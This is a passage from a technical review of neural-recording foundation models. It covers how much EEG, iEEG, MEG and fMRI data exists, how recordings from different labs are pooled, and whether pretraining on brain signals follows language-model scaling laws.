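| EEG, Harvard | 142,000 to 1.8 million | 72,000 | 10–130 billion | 510 million to 6.5 billion |
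| iEEG | 3,500–10,000 | 324,000 | 1.1–3.2 billion | 60–160 million |
| MEG | 1,100–2,500 | 1.44 million | 1.6–3.6 billion | 80–180 million |
| fMRI | 16,000–26,000 | 50,000 | 0.8–1.3 billion | 40–65 million |

Human spike recordings total a few hundred hours at most. If each of 256 electrodes produced one token per second, that much data would support a model with about 14 million parameters.

MEG has about 1% as many hours as the EEG in the first row but a quarter as many tokens. Without the Harvard data, the total is 12–24 billion tokens, enough for a model with 620 million to 1.2 billion parameters. This total assumes that fMRI and EEG tokens are interchangeable, which nobody has shown.

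Researchers have already built models larger than the rule allows. The largest model in *LaBraM at Scale* has 1.97 billion parameters and was trained on 25,067 hours of mostly clinical EEG. At 20 electrodes, that comes to about one token per parameter. The largest version of DIVER-1, with 1.83 billion parameters, would have 0.7 or 7 tokens per parameter, depending on the patch length.

Turning the calculation around gives the hours that a model of a chosen size would need:

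| Parameters | Tokens | EEG, 20 electrodes | iEEG, 90 contacts | MEG | fMRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 280,000 | 62,000 | 14,000 | 400,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1.9 million | 430,000 | 97,000 | 2.8 million |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 19 million | 4.3 million | 970,000 | 28 million |

Recording enough fMRI data to train a model with 1 billion parameters would cost $200–400 million in scanner time alone, at the hourly price that Ooi and colleagues assume. For 70 billion parameters, it would cost $14–28 billion. MEG needs fewer hours, but recording 970,000 hours would take about two years even if all the world's 200–300 MEG machines ran 2,000 hours a year.

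Training on the same data repeatedly would make the smallest of these models feasible. With four passes through the data, a 1-billion-parameter model would need about 75,000 hours of 20-electrode EEG, which is less than the public supply, and a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 520,000 hours, which only the Harvard database might provide. A 70-billion-parameter model would need at least 1.2 million hours, regardless of the number of passes.

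### Limited data or limited computation?

The 20-to-1 rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation, but brain researchers usually run out of recordings before they run out of computation. FlatGPT's eight passes took about 14 hours on a single graphics processor and roughly 10^19 operations, about 60,000 times fewer than Chinchilla. A laboratory in this position can use computation inefficiently if doing so gets more out of its data.

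Muennighoff and colleagues tested this situation with text. They limited their models to 100 million unique tokens, for which the best model with a single pass has about 7 million parameters. The lowest loss came from models with 20–60 times as many parameters and 20–60 passes. This loss was less than half the single-pass loss, but reaching it took about 7,000 times as much computation. They also found that as computation increases, the number of passes should grow somewhat faster than the number of parameters.

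By this standard, FlatGPT is not too big. The 20-to-1 rule gives about 30 million parameters for 605 million tokens, and FlatGPT has 11 times that many, which is still well below the multiples that worked best for text. A laboratory can therefore reasonably train a model larger than the table above lists for its dataset, as long as it checks on held-out data that the extra parameters and passes over the recordings still help.

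### How text corpora compare

Text is far more plentiful than neural recordings. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 language models on about 36 trillion tokens, according to its 2025 technical report. That is 1,500 to 3,000 times the public neural data outside Harvard, as counted above. Including Harvard's recordings at their highest estimated length lowers the ratio to about 230. Even Chinchilla's 2022 dataset was 60 to 110 times the size of the neural total without Harvard.

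Languages with little text online are a closer comparison. Muennighoff and colleagues note that after filtering, a standard web collection has on the order of 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. FlatGPT's training set is about six times that size. But developers can supplement Basque with text in other languages, and a person who reads Basque can judge what the model writes. Csaky had to compare generated MEG signals with real ones statistically, because nobody can judge them by reading them.

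### Does the rule apply to brain signals?

All these figures, including FlatGPT's 420 hours, depend on how much signal goes into a token. Csaky also tried a version of FlatGPT that predicts the four codebook entries of each stream together, which cuts the rate to 100 tokens per second. It trained faster, but the signals it generated broke down sooner. At the other extreme, a designer could make every sample from every region a separate token.

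| How the designer cuts the signal | Tokens per second | Tokens in 420 hours | Tokens per parameter | Hours needed for 20 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four codebook entries predicted together | 100 | 151 million | 0.45 | 18,700 |
| FlatGPT | 400 | 605 million | 1.8 | 4,700 |
| One token per sample per region | 6,800 | 10.3 billion | 31 | 270 |

Every row uses the same recordings and model size, but the estimated need ranges from 270 to 18,700 hours. With one token per sample, FlatGPT would have more than enough data. This cannot be right as a claim about the brain, because dividing a recording into more tokens adds no information to it.

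Measuring data in bytes instead of tokens offers a partial solution. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained 988 language models and varied the average token length from 1 byte to 12. In the tests with a moderate amount of computation, the best ratio was always about 60 bytes of text per parameter. At the usual 4.57 bytes per token, that is about 13 tokens per parameter, fairly close to the rule of 20. Splitting the same data into shorter tokens produces more tokens, but the model then needs proportionally more of them. If the same holds for brain signals, DIVER-1's 12.7 billion short tokens are worth no more than its 1.27 billion long ones.

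But it is unclear how to count the bytes in a brain recording. A FlatGPT token is a choice among 16,384 codebook entries, which takes 14 bits to store. By this count, the training data is about 1 gigabyte, or 3 bytes per parameter, which is about one-twentieth of what FlatGPT needs under the rule. If we instead count the 68-region signals that go into the tokenizer, at two bytes per sample, the same recordings contain 21 gigabytes, or 61 bytes per parameter, which almost exactly meets the rule. The difference is even greater for EEG. At 200 samples per second, the recordings in the first row of the modality table would support 48–91 billion parameters if we count raw bytes, compared with 360–680 million if we count one-second patches.

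The raw count is almost certainly too high, because successive samples and neighbouring sensors overlap so much. Csaky decided against giving each MEG channel its own tokens for this reason. One-second EEG patches have the same problem, since each electrode gets its own token. But a patch of 200 samples could contain more information than a piece of a word. Nobody has measured the net effect, so the direction of the error is unknown.

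Noise makes the comparison even harder. Much of a brain recording is unpredictable, so E in the Hoffmann formula is probably a much larger share of the loss than it is for text. A model could then get much better at recognising brain activity while its loss barely changed. Pretraining loss can also fall while performance gets worse, as in one run in *LaBraM at Scale* where accuracy on downstream tasks dropped by two percentage points.

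The token counts also don't reflect how many people the data comes from. FlatGPT's 605 million tokens come from about 1,300 people, many of them lying or sitting still, whereas a large text collection has millions of authors writing about different things. The scaling laws for text treat every new token as equally useful on average, but another hour of rest from someone already in the dataset may add much less than an hour from someone new.

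The calculation is more reliable for comparing collections divided into tokens in the same way. Whatever the token length, ten times as many hours from similar people gives ten times as many tokens. It is less certain that a brain model ten times larger requires ten times as many hours, because that ratio comes from models trained on text. *LaBraM at Scale* suggests a much weaker relationship for EEG, in which a model ten times larger benefits from only about twice as many hours. Extrapolated to 70 billion parameters, its formula gives about 340,000 hours instead of 19 million, but the formula was fitted to just 12 results from models with 5.8 million and 46 million parameters.

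## How are recordings from different people and machines pooled into one model?

A model needs inputs in a layout it can interpret, but brain recordings from different laboratories rarely share one. The four main solutions are to convert recordings into activity in a standard set of brain regions, give the model the position of each sensor, have it learn a description of each neuron, or add a separate input layer for each session. Pooling usually discards part of the signal, but it has helped EEG developers go from about 2,500 hours of pretraining data in 2024 to about 80,000 in 2026. Most of those hours come from a few archives.

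### Why recordings don't fit together

A recording is a grid of numbers with a row for each sensor and a column for each moment. Row 7 might be an electrode over the left motor cortex in one dataset and an electrode above the right eye in another, so a model trained on the two stacked together would learn nothing consistent about row 7. The number of rows also varies. *REVE* (El Ouahidi, Lys and colleagues, 2025) combined 92 EEG datasets with 3 to 129 channels each and 396 different electrode names in total.

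*EEG Foundation Models*, a review of ten early models (Kuruppu, Wagh and Varatharajah, 2025), lists other differences. Amplifiers differ in their filters and noise levels. Only some hospitals ask patients to breathe rapidly or look at flashing lights. Voltage is a difference between two points, so moving the reference electrode changes every channel. People's brains also differ in shape, so the same spot on the scalp can lie over different folds of cortex.

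Recordings made inside the skull are even harder to pool. Surgeons place iEEG electrodes differently in every patient, and no neuron in one person corresponds to a particular neuron in another. Even in one person, an implanted array can pick up different neurons from one day to the next.

Some of these differences are easy to remove. *CSBrain* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) filters out slow drifts and mains hum, converts every recording to 200 samples per second and divides the voltages by 100 microvolts. REVE instead rescales each session by its own average and spread. Sensor layout is harder to standardise. Neuro-GPT accepts only recordings from its 22 standard electrodes, so its developers had to convert test data recorded with a different layout. They estimated the activity inside the brain and then calculated what the 22 electrodes would have measured.

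Pooling can also introduce errors. El Ouahidi and colleagues found that code from earlier work apparently gave models the signal from a chin electrode instead of an EEG electrode in one sleep dataset.

### A common set of brain regions

In *MEG-GPT*, Huang, Cho and colleagues (2025) convert MEG sensor recordings into estimates of activity in 52 brain regions. They first align the sensors with an MRI scan of the person's head. They then estimate the activity at each point on a grid with 8-millimetre spacing, using a beamformer, a filter that combines the signals from all the sensors to estimate activity at one location. For each region, they keep the time course that accounts for most of the variation among its grid points.

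Activity in one brain region leaks into the estimates for its neighbours, so Huang and colleagues remove any correlation between regions that has no time lag. The sign of each time course is also arbitrary, so the same activity could appear as a rise in one person and a fall in another. An algorithm flips signs until the recordings match as closely as possible.

After these steps, region 7 is the same part of the brain in everyone. A tokenizer then assigns one of about 60 codes to every sample in every region, and the model learns to predict the next code. With each code, the model receives learned vectors for the region, the position in time and the person. The person vector lets the model reproduce individual characteristics, such as the slower alpha rhythm of older people. But someone outside the training data has no person vector, so Huang and colleagues discard the person vectors and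 learn new ones when they fine-tune the model on another dataset.

*MEG-Mamba* avoids this by calculating a vector from the recording itself. A small network computes the vector from counts of how often each of 92 codes occurs and how often each code follows another, so the model can process a new person's recording without further training. *MEG-Mamba* also replaces MEG-GPT's transformer, whose computation grows with the square of the input length, with a design whose computation grows in proportion to the length. Pretraining took 22 GPU-hours instead of about 400, and the model can use the previous 4 seconds of signal instead of 0.32.

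Regions suit fMRI because, as Thölke and colleagues point out, it already has an anatomical coordinate system and standard processing software. BrainLM, for example, reduces each scan to the activity of 424 regions and learns to fill in hidden stretches. Regions are less suitable for EEG, because the skull blurs the signal and most EEG datasets have no MRI scan of each person.

### The position of each sensor

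REVE keeps the original EEG channels and takes each electrode's position as an input. El Ouahidi and colleagues cut each channel into one-second patches and label each patch with its electrode's three coordinates and its place in time. A fixed formula expands these four numbers into several hundred sines and cosines, and a small learned layer adds an adjustment. The model adds the result to its representation of the patch.

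The formula works for any coordinates, so REVE can process recordings from electrode layouts that were not in its training data. If a dataset has no measured coordinates, El Ouahidi and colleagues infer them from the electrodes' standard names and drop channels they cannot place. During training, they randomly shift the positions by about a quarter of a centimetre to allow for different head sizes and imperfectly placed caps.

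REVE learns by reconstructing hidden patches of the recording. Neighbouring electrodes record nearly the same signal, so a model could fill in an isolated gap by copying from a nearby electrode. To prevent this, the developers hide whole blocks, covering electrodes within 3 centimetres and patches within 3 seconds, until 55% of the patches are hidden.

Coordinates make the model more flexible but not much more accurate. In a test on two tasks, the standard version, which uses coordinates, averaged 70.7% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for one that learned a vector for each electrode name. The learned-vector version cannot process an electrode it has never encountered.

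Other EEG models handle layout differently:

- *LUNA* compresses any number of channels into a summary of fixed size before the main part of the model processes it.
- SingLEM processes each channel separately. It can accept any layout, but it does not learn how channels relate to each other.
- CBraMod learns about position from the arrangement of the channels in its input. According to *Representational and Functional Robustness to Electrode Montages in EEG Foundation Models* (2026), its ability to adapt still depends on the layouts it saw in pretraining.

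Being able to accept varying channels seems to help a model. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (2026) compared 30 models and found that those with this ability did better than fixed-channel models in most of the layouts it tested.

### A learned vector for each neuron

Coordinates help little with spikes, because neighboring neurons can have quite different roles. *A Unified, Scalable Framework for Neural Population Decoding* (Azabou, Arora and colleagues, 2023) describes POYO, a model that instead learns what each neuron does. POYO represents each spike as a token that combines the time of the spike with a learned vector for the neuron that fired. It compresses one second of spikes into 512 internal tokens, regardless of the number of neurons, and then predicts the movement of the animal's hand. It also learns a vector for each session to account for differences in equipment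 and task.

To use POYO on a new session, researchers freeze the rest of the model and learn only the vectors for the new neurons and the new session. This requires a few minutes of recording labeled with known movements. Unlike the other models described here, POYO also needs movement labels for all of its pretraining data.

Azabou and colleagues trained one version of their model on 100 sessions from three monkeys. They measured accuracy as R², the share of the variation in hand velocity that a model predicts. When the monkeys reached for targets at random positions, models trained on single sessions averaged 0.84, and the pooled model reached 0.874 or 0.879 (the paper gives both figures).

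For a fourth monkey, which was not in the pretraining data, pooling helped only after the researchers fine-tuned the whole model. In a simpler reaching task, a model trained from scratch on each of this monkey's sessions scored 0.919. The pooled model scored 0.901 with new vectors alone and 0.938 after full fine-tuning. *Neural Encoding and Decoding at Scale* (2025) reports a similar benefit from pooling for another spike model, which decoded behaviour 4–11% better after pretraining on 74 sessions than after training on one.

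### An input layer for each session

The last method gives each session its own set of weights that converts its sensors into a shared format:

y = W_s × x

Here x is the list of sensor readings at one moment in session s, W_s is a matrix of learned weights, and y is the fixed-length list passed to the shared model. With 306 sensors and a shared format of 100 numbers, W_s would have 30,600 weights. The shared model receives only y, so it doesn't need to handle each session's sensor layout.

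LFADS, an earlier model of spike recordings, uses a matrix of this kind for each session. Azabou and colleagues note that researchers must give each matrix a suitable starting value, and that LFADS had only been used to combine sessions from one subject doing one task. The method is also hard to use with thousands of short recordings. A 20-minute clinical EEG contains little data for learning a matrix, and a new patient doesn't have a matrix yet.

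A compromise is to give each dataset its own layer. Thölke and colleagues describe an MEG model by Jayalath and colleagues that does this and adds a smaller adjustment for each person. Everyone recorded on the same scanner shares most of the weights, so each layer has far more data to learn from.

### How large the pooled datasets have become

The table lists some of the main models. LaBraM is an early EEG model that learns to predict codebook entries for hidden patches. *LaBraM at Scale* keeps that design but uses more data and larger models. Brain-OF, a recent model, combines fMRI with EEG and MEG. Parameter counts are for the largest version of each model.

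| Model | Modality | Hours | People | Parameters | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBraM | EEG | 2,535 | – | 369 million | Predict codes for hidden patches |
| CBraMod | EEG | Over 9,000 | Up to 15,000 | 4 million | Reconstruct hidden patches |
| REVE | EEG | 61,415 | 24,274 | 408 million | Reconstruct hidden patches |
| Scaled-up LaBraM | EEG | Up to 79,910 | – | 1.97 billion | Predict codes for hidden patches |
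| DIVER-1 | iEEG | 5,310 | 37 | 1.83 billion | Reconstruct hidden patches |
| MEG-GPT | MEG | 87–97 | 612 | 7.4 million | Predict the next code |
| MEG-Mamba | MEG | 87 | 559 | 3.4 million | Predict the next code |
| FlatGPT | MEG | 420 | About 1,300 | 336 million | Predict the next code |
| BrainLM | fMRI | 6,700 | – | – | Reconstruct hidden activity |
| Brain-OF | fMRI, EEG and MEG | About 40 datasets | – | 1.7 billion | Reconstruct hidden activity |
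| POYO | Spikes | Over 100 | 7 monkeys | About 13 million | Predict hand movement from labels |

The largest EEG training collection has grown about 32-fold since LaBraM appeared in 2024. The largest collection in *LaBraM at Scale* has 30% more hours than REVE's 61,415, although *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models for Decoding Alzheimer's Disease-Relevant Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes REVE's as the largest of any EEG model. Further growth will be difficult without new sources, because REVE's hours are already between a third and three-fifths of the public EEG outside sleep studies and the Harvard database. Those two sources, which REVE doesn't use, hold the largest untapped supply.

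REVE is also one of the few large models with about as much data as the language-model rule requires. Its recordings contain roughly 8–15 billion one-second tokens, depending on the average number of channels, or 20–37 tokens per parameter in the largest version. The developers trained on the data 17 times. However, *EEGDash Corpus* (2026), which retrained REVE on a different public collection, found that a flaw in the released code made each pass on 16 processors cover only about 64% of the batches and use some of them twice.

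### The same archives in many models

The totals in the table overlap heavily because models often train on the same datasets. Of the ten early models that Kuruppu and colleagues reviewed, five trained on the main Temple University corpus and a sixth trained only on Temple's seizure recordings. CBraMod also uses Temple data, and LUNA trained on Temple data plus a small Italian dataset. Among MEG models, MEG-GPT and MEG-Mamba were pretrained only on Cam-CAN, and FlatGPT was pretrained partly on it. Some projects also reuse collections assembled for earlier models. For example, *What masking geometry works best for EEG foundation models?* (2026) reused the open part of REVE's collection.

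Most of the recording hours in REVE's 92 datasets come from a few sources. Temple accounts for 44% of the hours. Another 37% come from 607 people in two PhysioNet datasets, nearly all of whom were in a coma after a cardiac arrest. The 28 brain–computer interface datasets together contribute 457 hours, less than 1%. El Ouahidi and colleagues add that most public EEG comes from North America and Europe.

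This reuse makes it harder to judge the models. If several models do well on Temple recordings, that could reflect familiarity with one hospital's equipment and patients. Two of the most common tests for EEG models, identifying abnormal recordings and identifying events such as epileptic spikes, use Temple recordings. El Ouahidi and colleagues removed the recordings used in these tests from REVE's pretraining data but kept others from the same hospital.

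### What pooling costs

Conversion to a common format discards data. Cam-CAN's MEG scanner produces 306,000 values per second, from 306 sensors at 1,000 samples each. MEG-GPT keeps 13,000 of them, or 4%, and FlatGPT keeps 6,800. Less information is lost than these figures suggest, because many of the sensor readings overlap. MEG-Mamba treats the 306 channels as containing only about 60 independent signals after standard noise removal. But lower sampling rates do remove information. At 100 samples per second, FlatGPT cannot represent any rhythm faster than 50 cycles per second. MEG-GPT's correction for signal leakage between brain regions also deletes any real activity that two regions share at the same instant. MEG-Mamba omits this correction.

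For EEG, the cost of keeping only a few shared electrodes depends on the task. El Ouahidi and colleagues tested REVE with fewer and fewer channels:

| Channels | Imagined left or right hand movement (chance 50%) | Imagined speech, five phrases (chance 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 82% | 57% |
| 16 | 79% | 47% |
| 8 | 78% | 29% |
| 1 | 66% | 21% |

Restricting the pool to the 19 or so electrodes of a standard clinical EEG would therefore do little harm to a model of hand movement, but it would remove much of the data a speech decoder needs.

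Cleaning can remove even more data. CBraMod excluded any signal above 100 microvolts, which is one reason its dataset has only about a third as many hours as the Temple archive. REVE kept such signals and capped only extreme values. This made its dataset larger but left in more artifacts from eye movements, muscle activity and loose electrodes.

Variety in the recordings can also stop a model from learning. Before settling on FlatGPT's design, Csaky tried several models that mix all MEG channels. They worked on a handful of sessions but collapsed when the training data grew to one full dataset, even though all of it came from a single study. Csaky concludes that robustness to differences between sessions is a major bottleneck. The paper gives no figures for these trials, so they don't show how common the problem is.

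Adding more datasets does not always help. A version of POYO trained only on one laboratory's data scored 0.879 on that laboratory's random-target sessions, while a version trained on data from several laboratories scored 0.866 on the same sessions.

When the researchers learned only new vectors, the wider version scored 0.933 on a maze task from elsewhere, compared with 0.896 for the narrower version. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *OmniEEG-Bench* that EEG models pretrained on more datasets tended to rank higher across 58 test datasets, although those models also differed in size and design. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* kept the design fixed and also found that more pretraining data improved results. A developer who knows where a model will be used may do better with a smaller, well-matched collection, while a general-purpose model benefits from variety.

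*EEG-FM-Compass* (2026), a review and benchmark, recommends screening downloaded EEG for dead channels and for recordings from people who performed the task poorly, because both are common. El Ouahidi and colleagues removed little from their own collection, but they call more selective curation an important next step and suggest that REVE itself could help choose which recordings to keep.

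## Does pretraining on neural data follow scaling laws?

Pretraining on neural data only partly follows scaling laws. In controlled studies, a model's loss on new recordings falls steadily as the training data grows, provided the new recordings resemble the training data. Nobody has shown that the loss falls at the same rate as for text, and the gains on downstream tasks are modest and uneven. Adding parameters beyond a few tens of millions helps little, so data currently limits these models more than size does.

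Discussions of brain foundation models often fail to distinguish three claims, any of which can be true without the others: that the loss falls as a power law, that the exponents match those of text, and that a lower loss improves decoding of behaviour, perception or disease. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in data cuts the loss by the same percentage, which gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

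### The controlled studies

Comparing published models reveals little about scaling, because they differ in design as well as in data. In a controlled study, researchers train many versions of one design and vary the amount of data, the number of parameters or the length of training.

Han and colleagues ran the widest sweep, using the iEEG model DIVER-1. They trained a 51-million-parameter version on seven portions of their 5,310 hours of data, from 1% to 100%. In separate runs, they varied the number of parameters from 13 million to 1.83 billion, the passes through the data from 1 to 64, and the number of patients from 2 to 16. They trained a new model for each number of passes so that the learning-rate schedule fitted the length of the run, which avoids the problem Hoffmann and colleagues found in the early work on text.

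Two groups studied fMRI. In *Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps*, Lane, Tripathy and colleagues (2025) flattened the folded cortex into a two-dimensional map and treated each scan as a video. Their model, CortexMAE, receives 10% of the patches in a clip and predicts the rest. Its training sets ranged from 110 hours (50 people) to 1,800 hours (880 people), all from the Human Connectome Project. Ye and colleagues trained their model, NeuroJEPA, on more than 200 datasets. It receives several overlapping excerpts from one stretch of a scan and learns to produce similar representations of them. Because NeuroJEPA doesn't reconstruct the signal, they used linear probes to measure scaling directly on 12 downstream tasks, such as predicting age or a diagnosis.

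In *iBrain*, Chen, Wang and Yue (2026) trained one model on iEEG and spikes together and tested how well it decoded monkeys' arm movements.

Mice are a useful comparison because researchers can record thousands of their neurons at once. In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) recorded 2.3 million neurons in the visual cortex of 73 mice, using a microscope that detects changes in calcium when neurons fire. The recordings contain more than 150 billion tokens. The model predicts hidden activity from other neurons, recent activity or the film the mouse is watching. It also decodes running speed and pupil position and size.

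| Model | Recordings | Range of data | Range of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVER-1 | Human iEEG | 53–5,310 hours (100-fold) | 13 million–1.83 billion |
| CortexMAE | Human fMRI | 110–1,800 hours (16-fold) | About 1–170 million |
| NeuroJEPA | Human fMRI | 2,585–63,401 recordings (25-fold) | 2.7–93 million |
| iBrain | iEEG and spikes | 500–7,160 hours (14-fold) | One size |
| OmniMouse | Mouse neurons | 8–323 sessions (40-fold) | 1–300 million |

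For EEG, the main evidence is the scaling formula in *LaBraM at Scale*, which is based on 12 results. MEG lacks a comparable study, and *MEG-Mamba* leaves the effect of more data and larger models to future work.

### Does the loss fall as a power law?

CortexMAE provides the cleanest evidence that pretraining on neural data follows scaling laws. Lane and colleagues fitted a power law to the loss from the three smallest training sets. The loss from the larger sets followed it when the models were tested on new people from the same project. On scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people looked at photographs, the loss also fell as the training set grew, but more slowly than the power law predicted.

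The same test failed for model size. The loss fell as the model grew to 37 million parameters and then levelled off, on both the familiar kind of scan and the photograph data.

DIVER-1's loss followed a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes as data, parameters or computation increased, as long as the number of passes over the data stayed the same. In short runs, however, the largest model's loss was much higher than this trend. Han and colleagues suggest that the model had trained too little, or that it was too wide for its 12 layers.

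They also fitted the Muennighoff formula, which allows for repeated data, to 31 models with one-second patches. It accounts for about 80% of the variation in loss.

Within these ranges, the loss falls approximately as a power law for iEEG and fMRI. The evidence is weaker for larger collections. The fitted loss falls by less than 3% across CortexMAE's 16-fold range, and over such a small change, a power law is hard to distinguish from a curve that is starting to flatten.

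### Do the exponents match those of text?

The exponent sets how quickly the loss falls, and the published values for neural data differ widely:

| Fit | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Text, formula with a floor | 0.348 | 0.366 |
| DIVER-1, one-second patches | 0.377 | 0.350 |
| DIVER-1, 0.1-second patches | 0.525 | 0.125 |
| Text, Kaplan and colleagues | – | 0.1 |
| CortexMAE | – | 0.01 |

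With one-second patches, DIVER-1's exponents are very close to those for text. But cutting the same recordings into shorter patches gives a data exponent about a third as large. Han and colleagues attribute the low value to an unreliable fit and caution against reading it as evidence that data matters less at that scale.

The close match also has a weakness, because all the models in the fit trained on the same recordings and differed only in size and number of passes. The data exponent therefore comes from the effect of repeating recordings, which the formula converts into an equivalent amount of new data. A direct estimate would use training sets of different sizes.

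CortexMAE's exponent of 0.01 suggests that adding data helps much less than it does for text. Ten times as much data lowers the loss by 2.3%, compared with 21% for an exponent of 0.1. Public archives hold about ten times as much resting fMRI as CortexMAE's largest training set, so if this trend holds, training on all of it would lower the loss by only about another 2%.

However, noise could account for the whole difference. A plain power law has no term for the part of the signal that no model can predict. Suppose 90% of the loss comes from noise, and the other 10% falls with an exponent of 0.1, as it does for text. Ten times as much data would then reduce the predictable part by 21% but the total by only 2%, and a plain power law fitted to the total would have an exponent of about 0.01. Lane and colleagues do not estimate how much of their loss is noise, so their models could be learning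 slowly or quickly.

The losses also measure different things. CortexMAE's, for example, is the squared error in a reconstructed brain map. The evidence so far therefore doesn't show that neural data scales with the same exponents as text, and DIVER-1's one close match may be a coincidence.

### Does a lower loss bring better decoding?

More pretraining data usually improves decoding, but the gains shrink quickly. In the clearest example, Han and colleagues kept DIVER-1's design fixed and changed its pretraining data. The test tasks were detecting speech and the start of a sentence in BrainTreebank, about 40 hours of iEEG from children watching films. A score of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect discrimination.

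| Pretraining data | Speech | Sentence onset |
|---|---|---|
| BrainTreebank itself | 0.770 | 0.859 |
| Same amount of outside data | 0.710 | 0.758 |
| 16 times as much outside data | 0.840 | 0.898 |
| 63 times as much outside data | 0.847 | 0.905 |

The outside data came from patients in another country and a different age group. At equal size it was clearly worse than BrainTreebank, but using 16 times as much outside data more than made up for the mismatch. The next fourfold increase raised the score on each task by only 0.007, less than the standard error of the scores.

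Model design also mattered. DIVER-1 scored 0.09 higher on speech than BaRISTA, an earlier iEEG model pretrained on BrainTreebank that scored 0.678, without using extra data.

The other studies found smaller gains:

| Model | Increase in data | Task | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CortexMAE | 16-fold | Which of 24 kinds of object a person saw | About 5 percentage points |
| CortexMAE | 16-fold | Age group | No clear trend |
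| iBrain | 14-fold | Monkey reaching through a maze | R² from 0.882 to 0.914 |
| iBrain | 14-fold | Monkey's arm movements, including after a bump | R² from 0.887 to 0.903 |
| OmniMouse, 5 million parameters | 40-fold | Pupil and running speed | Correlation from 0.59 to 0.69 |
| OmniMouse, 5 million parameters | 40-fold | Next second of neural activity | Correlation from 0.18 to 0.22 |

iBrain's improvement on the maze task removed 27% of the variation that the model had failed to explain, but most of it came before 2,000 hours. Labelled data had a much larger effect. On the bump task, doubling the share of labelled trials from 10% to 20% raised R² from 0.588 to 0.755, about ten times the gain from 14 times as much pretraining data. The two figures are not a perfect comparison, because Chen and colleagues measured the effect of pretraining data with all the labels available. Pretraining might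 help more when labels are scarce. They also fine-tuned the whole model, which can hide differences in what pretraining achieved.

Preparing the data well can help as much as collecting more. For CortexMAE, Lane and colleagues rescale every frame so that changes affecting the whole brain do not dominate. Without this step, accuracy at identifying objects fell from 31.4% to 26.3%, a drop about as large as the gain from 16 times more data.

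More pretraining data can coincide with worse decoding. Lane and colleagues also pretrained CortexMAE on UK Biobank scans, with up to ten times as much data as the Human Connectome Project (HCP) provides. These models did worse than the HCP models at identifying both the objects people saw and the tasks they were doing. Among the UK Biobank models, the one pretrained on the least data did best on the object task. They call this analysis preliminary because they had tested their UK Biobank processing much less than their HCP processing.

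Lane and colleagues found another inconsistency when they let each model finish its training schedule. More Connectome data then improved decoding of tasks from that project but not of objects in the photograph data. The five-point gain in the table came from models that had not completed the final stage of training, in which parameter updates shrink, and they suggest this may explain the conflict.

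Most of these experiments relate decoding to the amount of data rather than to the loss. Where researchers have tracked both decoding and loss, the loss predicts decoding imperfectly. CortexMAE's decoding and loss both levelled off at about 37 million parameters, but in one *LaBraM at Scale* run, accuracy dropped as the loss fell. A model can lower its loss by predicting slow, widespread fluctuations more accurately, which may not help with a task that depends on a small, brief response. Developers therefore need to test on downstream tasks during pretraining instead of relying on the loss.

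### More data, longer training or a larger model?

Han and colleagues recommend adding recordings first, training longer second and adding parameters last. Increasing DIVER-1's training data 100-fold lowered the loss more than increasing the model's size 140-fold. Extra data also gave the most consistent gains on four decoding tasks, while the gains from extra parameters were weak and mixed.

Training for longer improved decoding up to about 32 passes through the data, and scores fell slightly at 64. In the fitted formula, the constant for how fast repeated data loses value is 9.5 for one-second patches and 19.7 for 0.1-second patches, compared with 15 for text. By this estimate, 32 passes are worth about 10 passes of new data with one-second patches and 17 with 0.1-second patches. Ye and colleagues found a similar effect in fMRI. Their formula predicted new training runs with a third less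 error when it allowed repeated scans to lose value than when it counted every pass as new data.

The advice to add parameters last is less certain. The main comparison of model size and data used only two passes over the data, and large models need more passes to overtake small ones. Among the models with one-second patches, Han and colleagues trained only those with up to 204 million parameters for more than eight passes.

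DIVER-1 also estimates how a developer should divide a billionfold increase in computation. The table adds the division that the Hoffmann rule implies for text and the one that DIVER-1's fitted exponents imply if all the data is new.

| Basis of the estimate | Growth in model size | Growth in data |
|---|---|---|
| Text, Kaplan and colleagues | 3.7 million times | 270 times |
| Text, Hoffmann and colleagues | About 30,000 times | About 30,000 times |
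| DIVER-1, two-pass runs | Less than 20 times | More than 50 million times |
| DIVER-1, fitted exponents | About 20,000 times | About 46,000 times |

Han and colleagues contrast their two-pass estimate with Kaplan and colleagues' estimate for text, and the contrast makes iEEG look like the reverse of text. But the Hoffmann rule, which replaced Kaplan's recommendation for text, gives an even split between model size and data, and DIVER-1's own exponents imply a nearly even one. Han and colleagues explain that data affects the loss more in short runs, when it is still almost new to the model, whereas the exponents come from runs of up to 64 passes. Both calculations extend far beyond the 100-fold range of data they tested. Their experiments support a preference for data but do not show how strong it should be.

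Ye and colleagues compared fMRI models that had used the same amount of computation. Using more data improved results more than using a larger model on eight of the 12 tasks, and there was no clear difference on the other four. However, the estimated effect of more data was close to zero on every task, while larger models scored lower on nine. For predicting age in one autism dataset, the effect was +0.026 for data and −0.137 for size. For predicting sex in the Connectome data, more data lowered the score slightly, but a larger model lowered it more.

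The result therefore reflects the disadvantage of large models, which get fewer training steps on a fixed budget, more than the benefit of data. When Ye and colleagues left out the smallest budgets, the number of tasks that favoured data fell from eight to six. Their margins of error also don't include variation between repeated training runs.

The study used its formula to choose the best model for each of two budgets, based on five tasks. The chosen models had 2.7 million and 10.4 million parameters, although the study included models of up to 93 million. On six tasks from other datasets, the 10.4-million-parameter model had the highest average score among the fMRI foundation models compared.

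Larger models also gain more from extra data. In NeuroJEPA, this effect roughly doubled between the middle and the end of training. In mice, Willeke and colleagues found that larger models beat smaller ones only above a minimum number of sessions, and that their lead grew as more sessions were added. Adding parameters last is therefore sensible advice for current collections, but the best model size should rise as the collections grow.

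Making OmniMouse larger soon stopped helping, even with 150 billion tokens of data. The correlation between its predictions and the next second of neural activity rose from 0.18 with 1 million parameters to 0.25 with 80 million, and stayed at 0.25 with 300 million. Decoding of behaviour improved more, from 0.68 to 0.77, then fell to 0.76 in the largest model. Willeke and colleagues note that training on behaviour had not fully converged, so the largest model might have improved further.

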